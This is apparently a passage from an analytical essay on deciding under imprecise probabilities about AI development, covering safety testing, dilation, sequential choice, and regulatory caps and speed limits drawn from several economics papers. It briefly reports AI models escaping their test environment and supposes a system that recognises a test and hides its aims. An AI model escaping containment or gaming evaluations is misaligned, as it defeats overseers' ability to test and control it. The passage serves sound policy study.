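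Tan also predicts that smaller disasters won't slow the race. In 2026, OpenAI paused training after its models escaped their test environment, and Amodei cites the same incident as a reason to slow down. This is some evidence against Tan's prediction, although neither OpenAI nor Anthropic stopped developing AI.

Neither model gives its players a range of probabilities, but the formulas from Roussel and colleagues can show how a range would affect their choices. Suppose a catastrophe is nine times as bad as a safe win is good, as in the running example, with two equal states, W = 1 and σ = 0.1. If the risk from racing could be anywhere from 2 to 30 per cent, each state does better across the whole range to keep a pause as long as the other does. Whether to pause alone is indeterminate, because pausing alone is better only if the risk is below about 15 per cent. Above that, a racing rival gains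 so much speed by cutting corners that the state that pauses is very likely to lose, and it would still suffer any catastrophe.

A state in this position has good reason to find out whether its rival would reciprocate. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that it is serious, then try to negotiate a slowdown. It would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as it could without losing. The pause would use up some of the American lead, which Lifland thinks is already much shorter than the many years of slowdown that safety requires. But the United States would learn something about r that it can't learn while racing.

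## Testing, waiting and decisions made in sequence

A country that pauses to see whether its rival will do the same is paying for information before it makes a larger decision. A developer can do something similar by testing its technology before deciding whether to release it. In the running example the sign of building is indeterminate, because the probability of catastrophe, p, could be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.30. The sign of testing may still be clear. (The calculations below go back to assuming that nobody else builds the technology, so Hold is worth zero.)

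### What a test is worth

Suppose a test shows for certain whether a system would cause a catastrophe. The developer releases the system at full scale if it passes, which has probability 1 − p, and holds it back if it fails. Testing is therefore worth

10 × (1 − p) + 0 × p = 10 − 10p,

which is between +7 and +9.8. Its lead over Proceed is 90p, or 1.8 at the lower end of the range, and its lead over each of the other options is at least 5. So if the delay costs less than 1.8 units, testing is better than everything else on every probability in the range, and all the decision rules select it. If each year of delay cost half a unit, the developer could afford to wait about three and a half years for the result.

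Waiting has no such value on its own. A developer that waits a year and learns nothing faces the same options and the same range, minus whatever was lost by delaying. A developer can reverse a decision to hold but not a catastrophe, which is a reason to wait only if something might happen in the meantime to change its decision. The same is true of a regulator that slows development in order to learn.

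Real tests make mistakes. Suppose the test catches 90 per cent of dangerous systems and wrongly fails 20 per cent of safe ones. The developer then releases 80 per cent of the safe systems and 10 per cent of the dangerous ones, so testing is worth

0.8 × 10 × (1 − p) − 0.1 × 90 × p = 8 − 17p.

Before counting delay costs, this is better than Scale back, Stage and Hold across the whole range. It is worse than Proceed only if p is below about 0.024. The table compares several versions of the test with the original options.

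| Option | Expected value | At p = 0.02 | At p = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect test, hold if it fails | 10 − 10p | +9.8 | +7 |
| Test with 90% catch rate, hold if it fails | 8 − 17p | +7.66 | +2.9 |
| Test with 90% catch rate, stage if it fails | 8.8 − 35.8p | +8.08 | −1.94 |
| Test with 50% catch rate, hold if it fails | 8 − 53p | +6.94 | −7.9 |
| Proceed without testing | 10 − 100p | +8 | −20 |
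| Stage without testing | 4 − 24p | +3.52 | −3.2 |
| Hold | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The catch rate is hard to measure because a developer has no sample of catastrophic systems to try the test on. If the rate could be as low as 50 per cent, the worst-case value of testing falls to 8 − 53p. Stage is then better than testing when p is above about 0.14, and Hold is better than testing when p is above about 0.15, so maximality again permits both and Γ-maximin selects Hold. Even a system that passes a test with a 50 per cent catch rate could still have a probability of catastrophe as high as 0.21, which is above break-even for both Proceed and Stage.

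Testing is better than holding at every p in the range only if the test catches at least 79 per cent of dangerous systems. A company that relies on evaluations of its AI models to justify continuing would need evidence that the evaluations meet a standard of this kind.

The test also has to be fairly safe. The calculations assume that nothing goes wrong before the developer releases the system, but in 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its test environment. At p = 0.30, if more than about 12 per cent of dangerous systems caused the catastrophe during the test, even the test with a 90 per cent catch rate would be worse than holding.

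### Why free information helps someone with one probability

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information can't lower the expected value of a decision for someone who has a single probability function and responds to the information in the best way. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, illustrate the result with two urns. Urn X contains ten black marbles and urn Y ten white ones. A fair coin toss determines which urn a marble will come from, and you can take a bet that pays 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. The bet has an expected value of 1 if you don't know which urn it is. If you can find out before betting, you will bet only when it is urn X, and your expected winnings rise to ½ × 3 + ½ × 0 = 1.5.

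The proof generalises this. With the information, you can choose the best option for each possible result, so your average payoff can't be lower than that of any single option chosen without it. Good counts information as free only if your options and their payoffs are the same whether or not you learn it. Being told the ending of a detective novel isn't free in this sense, because it makes the book less enjoyable. A safety test isn't free either if it gives a rival time to catch up or shows hackers how to misuse the system.

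The table seems to contradict the theorem, because at p = 0.02 the test with a 90 per cent catch rate is worse than Proceed even if it costs nothing. The reason is that holding is the wrong response to a failed test when p is that low. Most failures are then false alarms, and a system that fails has a probability of catastrophe of only about

(0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.98) = 0.084.

When a system that fails the test has a 0.084 probability of catastrophe, Stage is the best option. A developer that stages the failures gets +8.08, slightly more than from Proceed, as the theorem requires. At p = 0.30, however, a system that fails has a probability of catastrophe of about 0.66, and staging it would be a serious mistake.

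A pass leaves the developer with a range of about 0.003 to 0.05, in which Proceed is always best. A failure leaves a range of 0.084 to 0.66, about twice as wide as before the test. Maximality permits both Stage and Hold in that range, so the developer still doesn't know which to choose.

### Evidence that widens the range whatever it shows

Every possible result of a test can leave someone less certain, which philosophers call dilation. This is stranger than one result doing so. Roger White used an example of dilation to argue against credal sets.

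Suppose you have no idea whether some claim C is true, so that your credence in it runs from 0 to 1. A friend who knows the answer paints over both sides of a fair coin so that you can't tell heads from tails. Your friend then writes whichever of "C" and "not C" is true on the heads side, writes the other on the tails side, and tosses the coin. It lands with "C" showing, so it has landed heads if C is true and tails if C is false.

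Before the toss, your credence in heads was exactly 0.5. Now take a member of your credal set that gives C a probability of q. On this function, the coin lands heads and shows "C" with probability q/2, and it lands tails and shows "C" with probability (1 − q)/2. The total is ½, so the probability of heads, given that you see "C", is

(q/2) / (1/2) = q.

Since q can be anything from 0 to 1, so can your new credence in heads. The same would be true if the coin had shown "not C", because the probability of heads would then have been 1 − q. You therefore knew before looking that your credence in heads would go from exactly 0.5 to the whole range from 0 to 1, whichever side you saw. White thinks this is absurd. You could keep your credence in heads at 0.5 only by also giving C a probability of 0.5, and you learned nothing about C from the toss.

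The example is less damaging than it looks. No probability function in the credal set implies that you should expect to become less informed. On each one, the side showing is good evidence about how the coin landed, but the functions differ on whether it supports heads or tails, because that depends on whether C is true. The two ranges hide this difference because they don't show that a function giving heads probability q after one result gives it 1 − q after the other. Once you see the side showing, asking whether the coin landed heads amounts to asking whether C is true, and you had no idea about C.

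A developer could be in this position if it didn't know which result of a test was bad news. An AI system that behaves perfectly throughout a test might be safe, or it might have recognised the test and hidden its aims. If the developer can't say which explanation is more likely, either perfect behaviour or a few small lapses could leave it more uncertain than before.

### Paying not to find out

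Dilation causes a practical problem for Γ-maximin. Bradley and Steele change the urn example so that the ten black and ten white marbles could be divided between the two urns in any way, with ten marbles in each. The probability of drawing a black marble is still exactly 0.5, so the bet is worth 1. But if you learn which urn the marble will come from, the probability of black could be anything from 0 to 1, and the bet's expected value anything from −1 to +3. Someone who uses Γ-maximin would then refuse the bet, whichever urn it was. If they foresee this, they will value learning at 0 and not learning at 1, so they will pay any amount below 1 to remain ignorant.

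The same thing happens with the earlier test that sorted systems into type A and type B. Proceeding without the test was worth +4. The test would lead the developer to choose Stage, which was worth only +2.56 before the test. A developer that follows Γ-maximin would therefore give up as much as 1.44 units to cancel a free safety test.

Testing can still be worthwhile under this rule. With the range of 0.02 to 0.30, the developer would give up as much as 2.9 units for the test with a 90 per cent catch rate, because it knows that a failure is bad news and a pass is good news. A company that refuses a test because the result would be hard to interpret should have to show that neither result would point clearly in one direction.

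Teddy Seidenfeld showed in 1988 that the problem affects many rules besides Γ-maximin. Suppose you prefer A to B, but prefer the gamble "B if Z happens, otherwise C" to the gamble "A if Z happens, otherwise C". This violates the independence axiom. If you wait to learn whether Z has happened, you will choose A when it has. Waiting therefore gives you the gamble you like less, so you would pay to choose before finding out. A rule that ranks every pair of options but violates the axiom in this way will sometimes require people to pay to avoid information.

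Maximality leaves some pairs of options unranked, and its results are milder. Bradley and Steele consider a member of the credal committee who is certain that all the black marbles are in urn X. If she were in charge, she would find out which urn it was and bet only if it was X, a plan she values at 1.5. But the whole committee will make the later choice, and maximality will permit it to bet or not, whichever urn it is. So for her, learning is worth −0.5, 0, 1 or 1.5, depending on what the committee does, and not learning is worth 1 minus the fee. Neither option is clearly better, so maximality permits paying to avoid the information.

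Bradley and Steele prove that maximality never requires anyone to avoid free information, because taking the information is always permitted. They argue that no plausible rule for credal sets can do better, and that we should therefore give up the claim that paying to avoid free information is always irrational. This is a drawback, because a company that would rather not know how dangerous its system is could cite maximality in its defence, at least where a test might widen its range of probabilities.

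### Elga's two bets

Credal sets can also cause problems when no new evidence arrives. Elga imagines someone offering you two bets, one after the other, on a claim H, such as that it will rain tomorrow. Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false. Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false. You know that both bets are coming, you care only about money, and nothing will change your opinion about H between them. If you take both, you are certain to gain $5.

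Suppose your probability for H runs from 0.1 to 0.8. The expected value of bet A then ranges from −$5 to +$12.50, and that of bet B from −$7.50 to +$10. Maximality and E-admissibility permit you to refuse A and then, a moment later, to refuse B, so you may end up with nothing when you could have had $5 for certain by taking both. A person with a single probability would never refuse both, because refusing A makes sense only if the probability of H is at least 0.6, and refusing B only if it is at most 0.4.

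A developer could make the same mistake with the two rival designs described earlier, where one gains 10 whenever the other loses 8. Building both guarantees a net gain of 2 if their payoffs can be added together, but the developer might reject one design in the spring and the other in the autumn.

A stricter rule could prevent this, such as requiring the developer to always use the midpoint of its range. But Elga points out that someone whose range is 0.1 to 0.8 would then have to put a value of exactly $45 on a ticket that pays $100 if H is true. If the evidence is too vague to support a precise probability, it is odd for it to support a precise price. Elga concludes that rules for credal sets are either too permissive or too strict, and that a perfectly rational person would have precise probabilities.

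This conclusion is of limited use to a developer. Elga allows that the same evidence could make more than one precise probability reasonable, so the argument gives the developer no reason to choose 0.02 over 0.30. Someone can also accept that refusing both bets is permissible. Levi, whose rule permits this, saw no obligation to use the same probability function for two separate decisions, and Elga admits to having no further argument against people who find this acceptable. But refusing both bets is hard to accept when the two decisions are a minute apart and the person knows about both in advance.

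Others have tried to defend credal sets against the example. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that a person with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, finds that some but not all models with credal sets satisfy a slightly weaker principle than Elga's.

### A developer that decides again at every model

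A company that builds a series of AI models has to decide many times, so the possible replies to Elga matter more to it than to someone facing two bets. Suppose each new model costs 1 unit to train, and the company can then release it at full scale or shelve it. Training and releasing a model is worth 9 − 100p, which is between −21 and +7. Maximality permits training because releasing the model might be worthwhile. Once the company has trained the model, it can't recover the unit, and maximality permits it to shelve the model. If it does this with ten models, it loses 10 units for certain and releases nothing, although maximality permitted every step.

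One possible reply is that acting should narrow your range of probabilities, so that when you refuse bet A, you drop every probability on which refusing it was a mistake. Your range for H shrinks to between 0.6 and 0.8, and you then have to accept bet B. Elga objects that you have learned nothing about H. If you put on a raincoat because you can't tell whether it will rain, wearing it shouldn't make you confident that it will.

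The objection is even stronger in the developer's case. Training is worthwhile only if p is at most 0.09, so a developer that trained a model would have to narrow its range to between 0.02 and 0.09. It would then be confident that its technology was safe because it had decided to spend money on it. Releasing the model would be better than shelving it at every probability in that range, and unless new evidence arrived, the developer would also have to train and release every later model.

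Builes, Horowitz and Schoenfield, in *Dilating and Contracting Arbitrarily*, defend moving from a range of probabilities to a single number without new evidence. They argue that someone who cares only about being accurate has no reason to avoid this move but does have a reason to avoid the reverse. If both moves were rational, a person who gave a probability of 0.1 to intelligent life on other planets could switch to a range of 0 to 1, and from there to 0.9, just because it would be fun to believe in aliens. But their argument only permits people to settle on a number. The narrowing reply depends on the much stronger claim that people must settle on numbers that fit their last decision.

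Another reply is to choose between whole plans instead of single steps. Kikuti, Cozman and Shirota Filho (2010), in *Sequential decision making with partially ordered preferences*, call a person resolute if they compare all the complete plans at the start and then keep to the one they choose. A resolute person would never refuse both bets, because taking both is better than refusing both on every probability. They also have no reason to avoid free information, because they can plan to ignore it. In the example with types A and B, the developer can plan to run the test and proceed whatever the result.

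Elga objects to this reply with the example of Sally, who cares only about money. She is considering bet B in two situations. In one she has already refused bet A, and in the other nobody offered it to her. Refusing B has the same consequences in both, so Elga thinks it can't be irrational in one and rational in the other. If breaking a plan costs Sally nothing, he thinks a rule against it makes no more sense than a rule against breaking mirrors. Philosophers such as David Gauthier and Edward McClennen reply that people who keep to their plans do better, by their own standards, than people who don't.

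In the training example, Sally's side of the argument is more convincing. Training a model and shelving it is worth −1, which is worse than never training it, so a resolute developer would rule that plan out. It would then have to release any model it trained, even though a company given the same model could shelve it. The developer would be taking a gamble with an expected value as low as −20 to avoid wasting 1 unit, which is the sunk cost fallacy. Keeping to the plan makes better sense with types A and B, because proceeding was clearly the best plan before the test, whereas training and releasing was only one of the permissible plans.

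A resolute developer also has many plans to compare. Four options for each of ten models make more than a million possible sequences, even if no choice depends on what the developer has learned. Kikuti and colleagues cite limited computing resources as one reason to prefer decision-makers who consider only the choices still ahead of them.

In backward induction, a person works out what they will choose at the last step and treats that choice as fixed when deciding at the step before. Bradley and Steele use the example of Odysseus, who knew he would jump overboard when he heard the sirens and so had his crew tie him to the mast.

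With backward induction, Γ-maximin gives good results in both examples. *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (Elga 2012) withdraws the claim that the rule can permit refusing both bets. A person who takes bet A will also take bet B, because a sure $5 is better than the worst expected value of A alone. If they refuse A, they will refuse B too and end up with nothing. They foresee this, so they take A. In the same way, the developer foresees that it would shelve the model, so it doesn't pay to train it. But the same reasoning leads someone who uses Γ-maximin to pay for ignorance.

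Backward induction doesn't help much under maximality, because the developer can foresee only that it will be free to release the model or shelve it. Training might therefore prove worthwhile, so maximality still permits it.

A good test helps the developer more than any of these replies. If the developer trains a model, uses the test with the 90 per cent catch rate, and releases the model only if it passes, the result is worth 7 − 17p before subtracting losses from delay. That is at least +1.9 at every probability in the range, so this plan is better than not training. After a pass, releasing the model is the best option at every remaining probability, so the developer needs no special resolve to carry out the plan.

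The developer does need the resolve to hold a model back after it fails. Maximality would permit a staged release instead, and if p is 0.30 that would turn a gain of 1.9 into a loss of 2.94. A developer that can't predict how it will respond to a failure can't be sure that training and testing is better than doing nothing. It could bind itself in advance, as Odysseus did, by giving someone outside the company the power to block the release of a model that fails. The result would be about 0.4 units worse if p is 0.02, when most failures are false alarms, but more than 4.8 units better if p is 0.30. A published promise would be weaker than an outside veto, since the company could revise it before the next model. But it would still answer part of Elga's objection, because a company that breaks a public promise, unlike Sally, usually loses something it cares about.

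Elga's example also assumes that nothing changes between the bets, while a developer normally learns something from each model before deciding about the next. Shelving a model after training it can be a sensible response to what the developer learned. But if the developer has shelved several models and can't say what evidence would lead it to release one, it is in much the same position as the person who refuses both bets, and it would do better not to train the next.

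## Limits on the pace of development that hold in the worst case

An outside regulator with the power to block a release would know less about the system than its developer does. The developer may also care less than the regulator about harm to other people. Economists have looked for policies that give good results even in the worst case the regulator takes seriously. How cautious such a policy is depends on what the regulator counts as unknown, which could be what the developer will learn, how much risk the developer will accept, or how quickly safety research reduces the danger. Most of these economists' models still assume the regulator has a single probability that the technology is harmful, which the developer in the running example lacks.

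### A limit that moves with the evidence

*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2025) models a technology that is either beneficial or harmful. A firm chooses how far to develop or deploy it and can't go back. Each further step makes society better off if the technology is beneficial and worse off if it is harmful. The firm and the regulator start with the same estimate of the probability that it is harmful. Both learn as development proceeds, but the firm learns at least as much as the regulator. The firm also tolerates more risk, perhaps because other people bear part of the harm or because it is racing its competitors.

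The regulator can tax or subsidise each level of development, or ban everything above some level, and it can change these terms as it learns. It knows how its own evidence will arrive, but not what else the firm will find out, and it may not know the firm's attitude to risk. Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the policy whose expected value to society is highest when these unknowns are as unfavourable to that policy as possible. This has the same form as Γ-maximin, except that the worst case covers what the firm might learn and want, while the starting probability that the technology is harmful stays fixed.

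The best policy imposes no extra tax on development up to a limit and bans it beyond that. The limit is the point where the regulator would stop if it ran the project itself, using only its own evidence. It therefore loosens after reassuring evidence and tightens after worrying evidence. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this an adaptive sandbox, after the "regulatory sandboxes" in which financial firms try out new products under restrictions.

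Their first theorem shows that no policy guarantees more than the adaptive sandbox. The firm might know nothing that the regulator doesn't, in which case the regulator could do no better than run the project itself, so no policy can guarantee a better outcome than that. The adaptive sandbox guarantees an outcome at least that good, whatever the firm learns. If the firm develops up to the limit, the outcome is the same as if the regulator had run the project. If it stops earlier, it has seen something bad enough to deter a company that tolerates risk, so a more cautious regulator with the same information would have stopped too.

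This last step explains why there is no tax below the limit. A tax might make the firm stop for reasons unrelated to danger, and a subsidy might keep it going after bad news. Some policies with subsidies offer the same worst-case guarantee as the sandbox. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that the sandbox does at least as well as any such policy that doesn't alternate between taxing and rewarding progress, whatever the firm learns, and sometimes does better. They cite a 2025 review by the legal scholar Hilary Allen, who found that financial regulators had become cheerleaders for the firms in their sandboxes.

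A drawback of the policy is that even a firm with overwhelming evidence of safety has to stop at the limit unless it can convince the regulator. Koh and Sanguanmoo reply that this drawback is small if the regulator learns quickly, because the regulator soon moves the limit. If the regulator learns slowly, they argue, policies without a hard limit can have very bad results. That is a good reason to have some limit, but it doesn't show that the regulator has set it at the right level.

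### How a little good news can do harm

The hard limit prevents the danger that Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism. In a version of the running example, everyone agrees that the probability of catastrophe, p, is 0.30, but the firm would bear only 30 of the 90 units of harm. Proceeding is worth 10 − 100p to society and 10 × (1 − p) − 30 × p = 10 − 40p to the firm. The firm breaks even at p = 0.25, so it holds back at 0.30.

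Now the firm runs a test that catches a quarter of dangerous systems and never raises a false alarm. If the system passes, the probability of catastrophe falls to

(0.75 × 0.30) / (0.75 × 0.30 + 0.70) = 0.243,

and the firm goes ahead. Including the cases in which the test stops the release, society's expected value is 0.70 × 10 − 0.225 × 90 = −13.25. Without the test it would have been zero. The test was accurate as far as it went, but it reassured the firm just enough to take a risk that society would refuse.

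A tax of 6 units on release would solve this particular problem by lowering the firm's break-even probability to society's 0.10. But to set the right tax, the regulator would have to know how much of the harm the firm bears. If the firm bore only 10 units, proceeding would be worth 4 − 20p to it after the same tax, and it would go ahead at any risk below 0.20.

When development has many levels, a tax can fail even if the regulator knows the firm's preferences. In the worst case, nothing bad happens at each step, and the firm becomes just confident enough to take the next one. A tax that corrects the firm's incentives at the current probability may not correct them once that probability changes. If nothing stops development outright, a fairly small difference in attitudes to risk can then make the worst-case loss much larger. Koh and Sanguanmoo give an example in which γ measures how quickly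 extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 2 for the regulator and 1.6 for the firm, society's worst-case payoff settles at about −3 as the possible scale of development grows. If the firm's γ is 1.4 instead, the loss grows without bound.

### Learning by doing and learning by waiting

A limit on how far a firm may develop a technology doesn't determine how fast it may get there. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) adds time to the model. People learn about a technology both by using it on a larger scale ("learning by doing") and as time passes ("learning by waiting"). Sam Altman has defended learning by doing, arguing that AI companies can deal with the risks only by releasing products and learning from them. Learning by doing is risky because nobody can undo the increase in scale if the technology proves dangerous, while learning by waiting delays the benefits. The model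 also allows for side effects that appear only once a technology is widespread and has been in use for years.

Suppose the developer in the running example could release its technology at a tenth of full scale for a year, with a tenth of the gain and a tenth of the loss. The year would reveal half of all dangerous systems, and delaying the rest of the release would cost 1 unit. Expanding to full scale unless the danger becomes apparent is then worth

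0.1 × (10 − 100p) + 0.9 × (10 × (1 − p) − 0.5 × 90 × p) − 1 = 9 − 59.5p.

| Plan | At p = 0.02 | At p = 0.12 | At p = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full scale at once | +8 | −2 | −20 |
| A tenth, then full scale if no danger appears | +7.81 | +1.86 | −8.85 |
| A tenth, and never more | +0.8 | −0.2 | −2 |
| Hold | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A regulator that knew p was 0.12 would cap the release at a tenth of full scale in the first year. In the second year, it would either raise the cap to full scale or keep it at a tenth, depending on what had happened.

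The regulator can cap the technology's scale in each period, revise the cap as evidence arrives, and leave the firm free below it. As with the sandbox, the caps follow the release plan the regulator would choose if it were in charge. Koh and Sanguanmoo's first theorem about speed limits shows that these caps give the best possible guarantee. The guarantee holds for any firm that tolerates more risk than society does, whatever extra information the firm gets.

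The proof has to cover firms that develop the technology more slowly than the cap allows. Such a firm may have had no bad news and may only want to keep its options open. Society then loses some benefits if the technology turns out well. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that whenever the firm expects to gain by staying at a lower scale, society expects to gain at least a fixed multiple of that amount, because the firm gives losses less weight relative to gains than society does.

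The other theorem is that, if there are finitely many possible scales, the speed limit is the only policy the regulator never has reason to replace among those with the best guarantee against both unknowns. The other policies with that guarantee reward the firm for going up to the cap. Once the firm was partway there, the regulator would do better to cancel the rest of the reward, so that a firm with growing doubts would stop. The speed limit offers no such reward, so the regulator has nothing to cancel. And when a firm reaches the cap and asks for more, the regulator can't tell whether the firm has strong evidence of safety or is only slightly more confident than before, so the regulator has good reason to keep the cap.

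Both results still hold if waiting also gives people time to make the technology safer, provided that the regulator accounts for this when it sets the caps.

Koh and Sanguanmoo are less cautious about AI than one might expect from their theorems. They think the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments was premature in hindsight, partly because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm since. But in their earlier paper, years without disaster are the kind of evidence that makes a firm slightly too confident. The lack of harm should reassure a regulator only to the extent that a dangerous system would probably have caused visible harm by now.

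### A regulator with a range of probabilities

These guarantees combine two decision rules. The regulator maximises expected value given its own evidence, but prepares for the worst from the firm. Koh and Sanguanmoo acknowledged in a 2024 draft of their earlier paper that the two rules are in some tension. A more practical problem is that a regulator that can't justify a single p can't say what it would do if it were in charge. In the table above, the right cap for the first year is full scale if p is below about 0.025, a tenth if p is between there and about 0.15, and zero if p is higher. The range from 0.02 to 0.30 includes values of p for each of these caps.

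The regulator could also apply Γ-maximin to p. If it receives no evidence of its own, the guarantee is easy to extend. A higher p makes every scale of release worse, so the worst case is always the top of the range, and the regulator should set the cap it would choose if it were sure that p was 0.30. The argument about firms that stop early then holds separately for each value of p.

With the figures in the table, this cap is zero, so the developer never runs the small release that might reveal the danger. Γ-maximin would permit the trial followed by expansion only if the year-long trial revealed at least 86 per cent of dangerous systems, instead of half. A regulator using this rule would therefore learn mostly by waiting. Waiting is safe if nobody else is building the technology, but it could last a long time if the evidence that matters comes only from use.

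If the regulator does receive evidence, it may not keep to its policy. Γ-maximin can lead someone to abandon a plan whatever the evidence shows, as it did with the test that sorted systems into types A and B. Under this rule, the regulator might choose a cap that it is sure to tighten later, and the firm might hurry to scale up before then. Maximality permits all three caps, so the regulator can't use it to choose among them.

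Whichever p such a regulator settles on, Koh and Sanguanmoo's results still give it a reason to express its decision as a cap and to avoid rewarding firms for reaching that cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo explicitly argue for a type of rule, not for any particular level of strictness.

### Gradual adoption and two-stage testing

A slow pace can be justified without worst-case reasoning. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) consider a risk-neutral planner who maximises expected value. In their numerical example, the planner initially thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a new technology will eventually cause a disaster, which would arrive after 20 years on average. The planner can introduce the technology in some sectors of the economy before others. If the disaster happens, half of the sectors that have adopted it can't switch back.

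The best policy is to adopt the technology first in the sectors where a disaster would do least damage. Adoption is slow at first and speeds up as years pass without trouble. If the new technology improves 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, full adoption takes about 40 years. If it improves 1.8 points faster, full adoption takes almost 60. The better technology spreads more slowly because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology does more damage in a disaster, and because faster growth makes a few years' delay less important to the total benefit.

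Firms in the model adopt the technology too early because they ignore part of the damage. A separate tax for each sector could correct this, but the government would need detailed knowledge of the possible damage. Banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until a fixed date is simpler and also better than no regulation.

In this model, planners learn only by waiting, so the starting probability matters for a long time. After t years without a disaster, the odds of one (the probability that there will be one divided by the probability that there won't) are e^(−0.05t) times what they were at the start. A probability of 20 per cent falls to about 8 per cent after 20 years and 3 per cent after 40. A planner who starts at 30 per cent would need about 61 years without a disaster to become as confident as someone who starts at 2 per cent. If the evidence allowed any starting probability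 from 2 to 30 per cent, the model would support adoption schedules that differ by decades.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, also use expected value, but they assume the developer's probabilities are more optimistic than society's. In their model, the regulator first either allows a full release or requires a test on a limited number of users. After the test, it either allows a wider release or withdraws the system. This two-stage policy achieves the best outcome by society's probabilities, and the regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes. A tax generally can't do this, because the developer's response depends on how much harm it privately expects. Guerreiro and colleagues see Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as a real example of such a test.

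Disagreement between two parties is different from ambiguity, since each party here has precise probabilities. The model may also make testing look more dependable than it is, because it assumes that useful information always reduces uncertainty, which rules out dilation, and that the regulator can still withdraw the system after the test. Even under these assumptions, a small test may show nothing. In one version of the model, the chance of learning something rises with the square root of the number of users. A test with 1 per cent of the users needed to guarantee information then has only a 10 per cent chance of producing any, and a test with a quarter of them has a 50 per cent chance.

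### A risk ceiling with a deadline

A regulator that slows AI development may want to promise both that the danger in any month will stay below a ceiling and that development won't fall so far behind schedule that a rival takes the lead. Gan asks when the regulator can keep both promises. In this model, the regulator doesn't know how productive safety research is, meaning how much protection a given amount of research provides. It knows only that productivity is above some lower bound, and a promise counts as a guarantee if it holds at every value above that bound.

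In the model, a laboratory divides its computing power between customers, research that makes models more capable, and safety research. The monthly hazard is the rate at which catastrophe strikes if it hasn't done so already. It rises with the model's capability and falls as safety knowledge accumulates:

hazard = hazard without any safety knowledge × e^(−S),

where S is the stock of knowledge. Adding about 0.69 to S halves the danger of every later model.

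Several of Gan's inputs are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts and policy proposals on AI. The group's example covers the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. The chance falls to about 40 per cent if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps that risk. Gan also takes from the group the assumption that there are three leading companies and the estimate that a rival would need about 12 months to catch up. That estimate sets the permitted delay.

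Gan chose the other inputs for illustration, assuming for example that computing power doubles every six months and that a laboratory at full speed uses half of it for capability and 5 per cent for safety. Gan treats the assessors' regime as a 12-month pause and infers from the fall to 40 per cent that a month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3 per cent of all later danger. The results use this productivity estimate as a benchmark, but nobody has measured it.

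The ceiling is a total hazard of 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6 per cent a month for each company. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's hazard would be at least 57 times the ceiling, so research has to halve the hazard almost six times. At the estimated productivity, this takes at least 17.2 months even if the laboratory does nothing else, and if productivity is *a* times the estimate, it takes at least 17.2/*a* months. The deadline allows 30 months (18 at full speed plus 12 of delay), so no policy can meet both the ceiling and the deadline if *a* is below about 0.57.

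Gan describes a policy that keeps both promises when productivity is somewhat higher. For 12 months the laboratory devotes all its computing power to safety research and builds nothing more capable. Because its computing power quadruples in that time, it can then follow the original development path a year late with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety research. This works whenever a is at least 0.69.

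| Productivity, compared with Gan's estimate | Fewest months of research needed | Can the regulator keep both promises? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | Yes |
| 0.69 | 25 | Yes, by learning first |
| 0.6 | 29 | Unknown |
| 0.5 | 34 | No |

At 0.69, the policy leaves an 8 per cent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 per cent in the full-speed scenario. Customers lose 13 per cent of the value of AI services over five years, and all of it over the first two because they receive nothing until month 30. If a regulator could rule out any productivity below the estimate, it could choose a version with 7.5 months of learning, which would lower the five-year loss to 4.1 per cent.

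The risk is low under this policy because the hazard reaches the ceiling only at the very end. The ceiling alone would guarantee very little. If the hazard stayed at the ceiling for all 30 months, the total chance of catastrophe would be 77 per cent, slightly more than at full speed.

Keeping both promises doesn't show that the technology is worth building either. Gan reports risk and lost services separately and doesn't convert one into the other. In the running example, a 13 per cent cut reduces the benefit of success to 8.7. At a productivity of 0.69, the risk is 8 per cent and the policy is worth 8.7 × 0.92 − 90 × 0.08 = +0.8. If the estimate is right, the risk is 2 per cent and the policy is worth +6.7. Full speed is worth −65.

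The guarantee also depends on everything the model treats as known. If half of the safety knowledge becomes useless as models grow more capable, a strategy of learning first works only when productivity is higher than the estimate. The bounds on productivity, however, don't depend on the 75 per cent figure. They are the same whether the risk at full speed is 25, 10 or 5 per cent, because Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion to the danger.

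### What the pacing proposals assume

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project listed four ways to slow the leading American AI companies. The government could temporarily stop them from improving their most capable models and direct all their computing power to customers. It could reserve minimum shares of computing power, such as 70 per cent for customers and 25 per cent for published safety research. It could require companies to use models at least nine months old for their AI research. Or it could cap the existential risk from each company at, say, 1 per cent a month, as judged by outside assessors.

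The first three options control how companies use their computing power. They fix how long development takes, but the danger still depends on safety research. Gan compares versions that each delay development by up to a year. If safety research achieves nothing, the minimum shares raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points and the rule about older models raises it by 16.8, because companies spend longer running each dangerous model. An early pause still lowers it by 4.7 points, because computing power keeps growing during the pause and the laboratory then passes more quickly through the most dangerous stage. A pause that begins after about month 13 raises the risk. None of these rules guarantees a level of safety, and a regulator that adopts one needs some reason to expect safety research to be productive enough.

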